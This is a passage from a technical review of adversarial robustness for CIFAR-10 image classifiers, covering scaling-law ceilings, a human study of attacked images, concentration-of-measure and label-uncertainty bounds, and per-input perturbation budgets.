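The ceiling is also sensitive to small errors in the fit. A second formula leaves a loss of 0.52 instead of 0.48, which lowers the ceiling to about 87%. The straight line reaches 100% accuracy at a loss of 0.34, but the networks used to fit it were all far from that point. We would expect some loss even at 100% accuracy, because the team trained with label smoothing.

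More fundamentally, a scaling law describes a particular training method. These networks shared one basic architecture and one form of adversarial training, and another method might level off at a higher accuracy. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) found a similar flattening for certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, where each doubling of the dataset helped less than the last. But *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) raised both ordinary and robust accuracy by training on a diffusion model's internal features as well as its images, rather than only adding more images. So the levelling off is consistent with class overlap but does not establish it.

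### What people see in attacked images

To test whether the remaining errors were due to the network, Bartoldson and colleagues had people classify attacked images. They used the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images for which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. Three members of the research team sorted every attacked image into one of the ten classes, with no time limit, and marked their confidence as low or high. They then did the same for the original versions. GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model that accepts images, also classified the attacked images.

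The people classified about 64% of the attacked images correctly, and their accuracy was 25% lower than on the originals. Assuming they would have recognised all 7,371 images on which the attack failed, their accuracy over the whole test set would be 90.46%, very close to the scaling-law ceiling. GPT-4 classified 44% of the attacked images correctly, which gives 85.31% by the same calculation.

Raters can misread a recognisable image, so an average error of about 10% does not mean that 10% of the images had lost their class. The team therefore called an attacked image valid if at least two of the four raters labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. The other 727 images, 7.3% of the test set, were invalid. For 39% of these, or about 280 images, most raters chose the same wrong class as the network. Most of the rest showed no clear object.

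The roughly 280 images are the best evidence that an attack within 8/255 can turn a picture of one class into a picture of another. An attacker can give a small, blurry image of a horse the outline of a dog by changing every pixel slightly in a coordinated way. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes similar cases on CIFAR-100 within the same limit, including a house that people saw as a road and a sea that they saw as a mountain, but gives no systematic count.

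The study is too small to determine the ceiling precisely, and its estimate could be too high or too low. The raters were three colleagues who know the dataset, so they are not a representative sample. The study also did not test random noise of the same size, which would have shown how much of the confusion came simply from degrading a 32 × 32 image. Some of the pictures were hard to classify even before they were altered, and the raters' mistakes on these original versions amount to 3% or 4% of the test set, a large part of the 10%.

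However, the attack targeted a network rather than people. An attacker who could optimise images against human vision would presumably fool people with more of them, including some of the 7,371 that the network still classified correctly. The choice of network also matters, because attacks computed on robust networks fool people more readily than attacks on ordinary ones, according to earlier work that Bartoldson and colleagues cite.

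*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) compared human judgments with the outputs of ImageNet networks that are robust at 4/255, and found that the networks' category boundaries could still differ substantially from people's. The close agreement at 90% therefore does not show that robust networks and people share the same boundaries.

### How both findings can be true

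An attacked image can look like a dog without being close to any dog in the dataset. A horse in the CIFAR-10 test set is at least 0.22 from every training image of another class, so after an attack at 8/255 it is at least 0.19 from every training dog. People do not recognise a dog by its pixel distance from a known photograph, and the 5,000 dogs in the training set are a tiny fraction of all the pictures that look like dogs.

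How much such an image limits every classifier's accuracy under attack depends on how often real dogs look like that. Suppose 10% of inputs are horses that an attacker can turn into a certain kind of dog-like picture, and natural photographs of dogs that look this way make up another 10%. Any classifier must then misclassify one group or the other, so it gets at least 10% of inputs wrong. If such dogs make up only 0.1% of inputs, the best classifier answers "horse" for all these pictures and gets just 0.1% of inputs wrong. If no real dogs look like that, the best classifier makes no errors on these pictures.

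In all three cases, a classifier that agrees with people answers "dog" and is marked wrong on the 10% of attacked horses. The human study therefore estimates the maximum accuracy only for classifiers that agree with people. Standard benchmarks keep the original label even when an attack changes what an image shows, so a network scores higher on those images if it disagrees with people.

A network could conceivably beat people in this way, because networks already do so on ordinary images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the best networks classify 99.5% of unperturbed CIFAR-10 test images correctly. The Bayes error for the original labels is therefore probably below 1%, although the annotators of CIFAR-10H disagreed about many of the images. The pixels of an image that people find ambiguous may still contain enough information to identify its class.

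A more demanding test of overlap would search many more images for pairs from different classes within 2ε of each other. It could use a collection like the 300 million different synthetic images on which Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best network. Many such pairs would be evidence of overlap if the generator had labelled its images correctly. If the search found none, that would be stronger evidence against overlap than finding none among 60,000 images, though it still wouldn't rule overlap out.

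### Limits from concentration of measure

Other theorems set limits on robustness without assuming that classes overlap. They rely on concentration of measure, which means that in many high-dimensional distributions, any region containing a modest share of the inputs is close to nearly all of them.

Suppose a classifier is wrong on a region A that contains a share α of the inputs. An attacker succeeds from any input within ε of A. The lowest possible adversarial error for a classifier with ordinary error of at least α is therefore

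min P(A_ε), over all regions A with P(A) ≥ α,

where A_ε is A together with everything within ε of it.

For a standard normal distribution and an L2 budget, the error region that grows least is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. If the error rate α is 5%, this boundary is 1.64 standard deviations from the centre. A budget of 1 moves the boundary to 0.64 and raises the error from 5% to 26%, while a budget of 4 raises the error to 99%. In 3,072 dimensions, two random inputs are typically about 78 apart, so an attack that covers a twentieth of that distance succeeds on almost all inputs.

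Concentration bounds differ from overlap bounds in three ways. They don't depend on the labels, so the limit is the same whether the classes are far apart or assigned at random. They apply only to classifiers that already make some errors, whereas overlap limits every classifier. And the prediction is judged against the true class of the altered input, not the original label.

Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, objected that these limits are unrealistic because they ignore the labels. When two Gaussian classes lie side by side, the error region that grows least under perturbation is a half-space at the outer edge of one class, far from the other. No sensible learner would misclassify exactly those inputs while correctly classifying the ambiguous ones between the classes.

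They therefore required the error region to contain inputs that people find ambiguous. For an image x with the label y, they define label uncertainty as

1 − p(y|x) + max p(y′|x),

where the maximum is over all the other classes y′. It ranges from 0 for a clear image with the right label to 2 for a clear image with the wrong one. A picture that 60% of people call a cat and 40% call a dog has an uncertainty of 0.8 if its label is "cat" and 1.2 if its label is "dog".

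Zhang and Evans computed this uncertainty for the CIFAR-10 test images, using the human labels in CIFAR-10H. More than 80% of the images scored below 0.1, and about 2% scored above 0.7. The average was below 0.1 for the whole test set, but between 0.17 and 0.23 for the images that leading robust networks misclassified. They then searched, among error regions with an average uncertainty of at least 0.17, for the one that grows least under attack.

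For a classifier with 8% ordinary error and a perturbation budget of 8/255, the estimated maximum robust accuracy was about 82% with label uncertainty and 90% without it. The best network at the time had reached 66%. The limit with label uncertainty depends heavily on the assumed ordinary error. At 5% error, it rose to about 91%, compared with 92% without label uncertainty.

Neither figure is a strict limit. The search built the error region step by step from boxes and could have missed one that grows less, in which case the ceiling would be higher. The threshold of 0.17 came from existing networks, so the result applies to classifiers that make the same kinds of mistake, and a better method might make different ones.

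Zhang and Evans suggest that uncertain inputs may explain more of the vulnerability of robust networks than concentration does. But one of their experiments indicates that images already ambiguous before an attack account for few of the failures. When they had a robust network abstain on the 2% of test images with the highest uncertainty, its accuracy under attack rose only from 59.5% to 60.4%. Its failures on those 200 images, roughly 170, made up only about 4% of the roughly 4,050 total.

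### Budgets that vary with the local margin

If a fixed budget is too large for some images, one remedy is to give each input its own budget. Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, argue that a classifier should be as robust at each input as the data allow there. They illustrate this with four points in the plane. On the left, a class 0 point at height 0.9 lies just below a class 1 point at height 1.1. On the right, the class 0 point is at height 0.9 and the class 1 point is at height 2.

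A horizontal boundary at height 1 resists every attack smaller than 0.1, and no boundary can do better on the left. On the right, however, it passes closer to the lower point than it needs to, since a boundary that rose to 1.45 there would leave 0.55 on each side. There is no reason to prefer the rising boundary if the attack budget is fixed at 0.1, and if it is fixed at 0.5, no boundary can protect both points on the left.

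Chowdhury and Urner's alternative uses the Bayes classifier to set a separate perturbation budget for each input. The budget is the radius of the largest ball around the input in which the Bayes classifier's prediction is constant. A learned classifier fails at that input if it predicts the wrong label or if its prediction changes anywhere in the ball. In the introduction's two-Gaussian example, an input at 2 would get a budget of 2 and an input at 0.1 a budget of 0.1. The Bayes classifier's error under this measure is the Bayes error, 15.9%, compared with 30.9% at a fixed budget of 0.5. Accuracy and robustness no longer conflict, although the inputs nearest the boundary get almost no protection.

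They also show that if a share t of inputs lies within ε of the Bayes boundary, the Bayes classifier's adversarial error is within t of the lowest possible, and the most robust classifier's ordinary error is within t of the Bayes error. A fixed budget ε is therefore safe when t is small. For some distributions, a budget slightly above the safe range makes the most accurate and the most robust classifiers disagree on half of all inputs.

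The Bayes classifier for real data is unknown, so Chowdhury and Urner estimate the budget from the training set. They set each example's budget to a fraction of its distance to the nearest example with a different label. If the fraction is at most one half, balls of this radius around examples with different labels never overlap. They then add random points from each ball to the training data. They prove that the nearest-neighbour rule still approaches perfect accuracy on such data when the input determines the label, and illustrate the method on small artificial datasets.

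The closest CIFAR-10 training images with different labels are 0.212 apart. With a fraction of one half, this estimate would therefore set even the smallest budget at 27/255, more than three times the budget at which people already fail to identify some images. The sample overstates the local margin for the same reason that it overstates the separation between classes. Wrong labels cause the opposite error, because one cat image labelled "dog" can shrink the budgets of all the cat images around it.

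A budget based on human judgments would avoid both problems but would take a lot of work, since people would have to look at attacked versions of each image. Bartoldson and colleagues propose the simpler step of dropping invalid images from the benchmark. Dropping the 727 images raises their network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for people from 90.46% to 96.46%. But which images are invalid depends on the network under attack, so a list made with one network may not suit another.

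### How much of the shortfall overlap could explain

As of 2026, the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is 75.28%. Bunzel found this by comparing 98 networks from RobustBench (*A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*), a public ranking based on AutoAttack. In late 2020, the highest on RobustBench was 65.87%. The current leader is a network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained, then modified using a method from *MeanSparse* (2024) that suppresses small variations in the network's internal features.

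The shortfall from 100% is 24.7 percentage points. About 6.4 of those points come from images that the network misclassifies even without an attack. Overlap cannot explain most of these errors, because the best ordinary networks misclassify only 0.5% of the test set.

Conflicts between known images explain none of the shortfall. If every image that people can no longer recognise counts as overlap, the 727 invalid images in the human study would account for 7.3 points, or about 30% of the shortfall, and the raters' average error would account for 9.5 points, or just under 40%. If only the images in which most people saw the same wrong class as the network count, overlap would account for less than 3 points. These counts come from attacks on the network before it was modified, so they are approximate for the current leader.

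Even by the highest of these estimates, about 15 points of the shortfall (60%) come from images that people still classify correctly after the attack.
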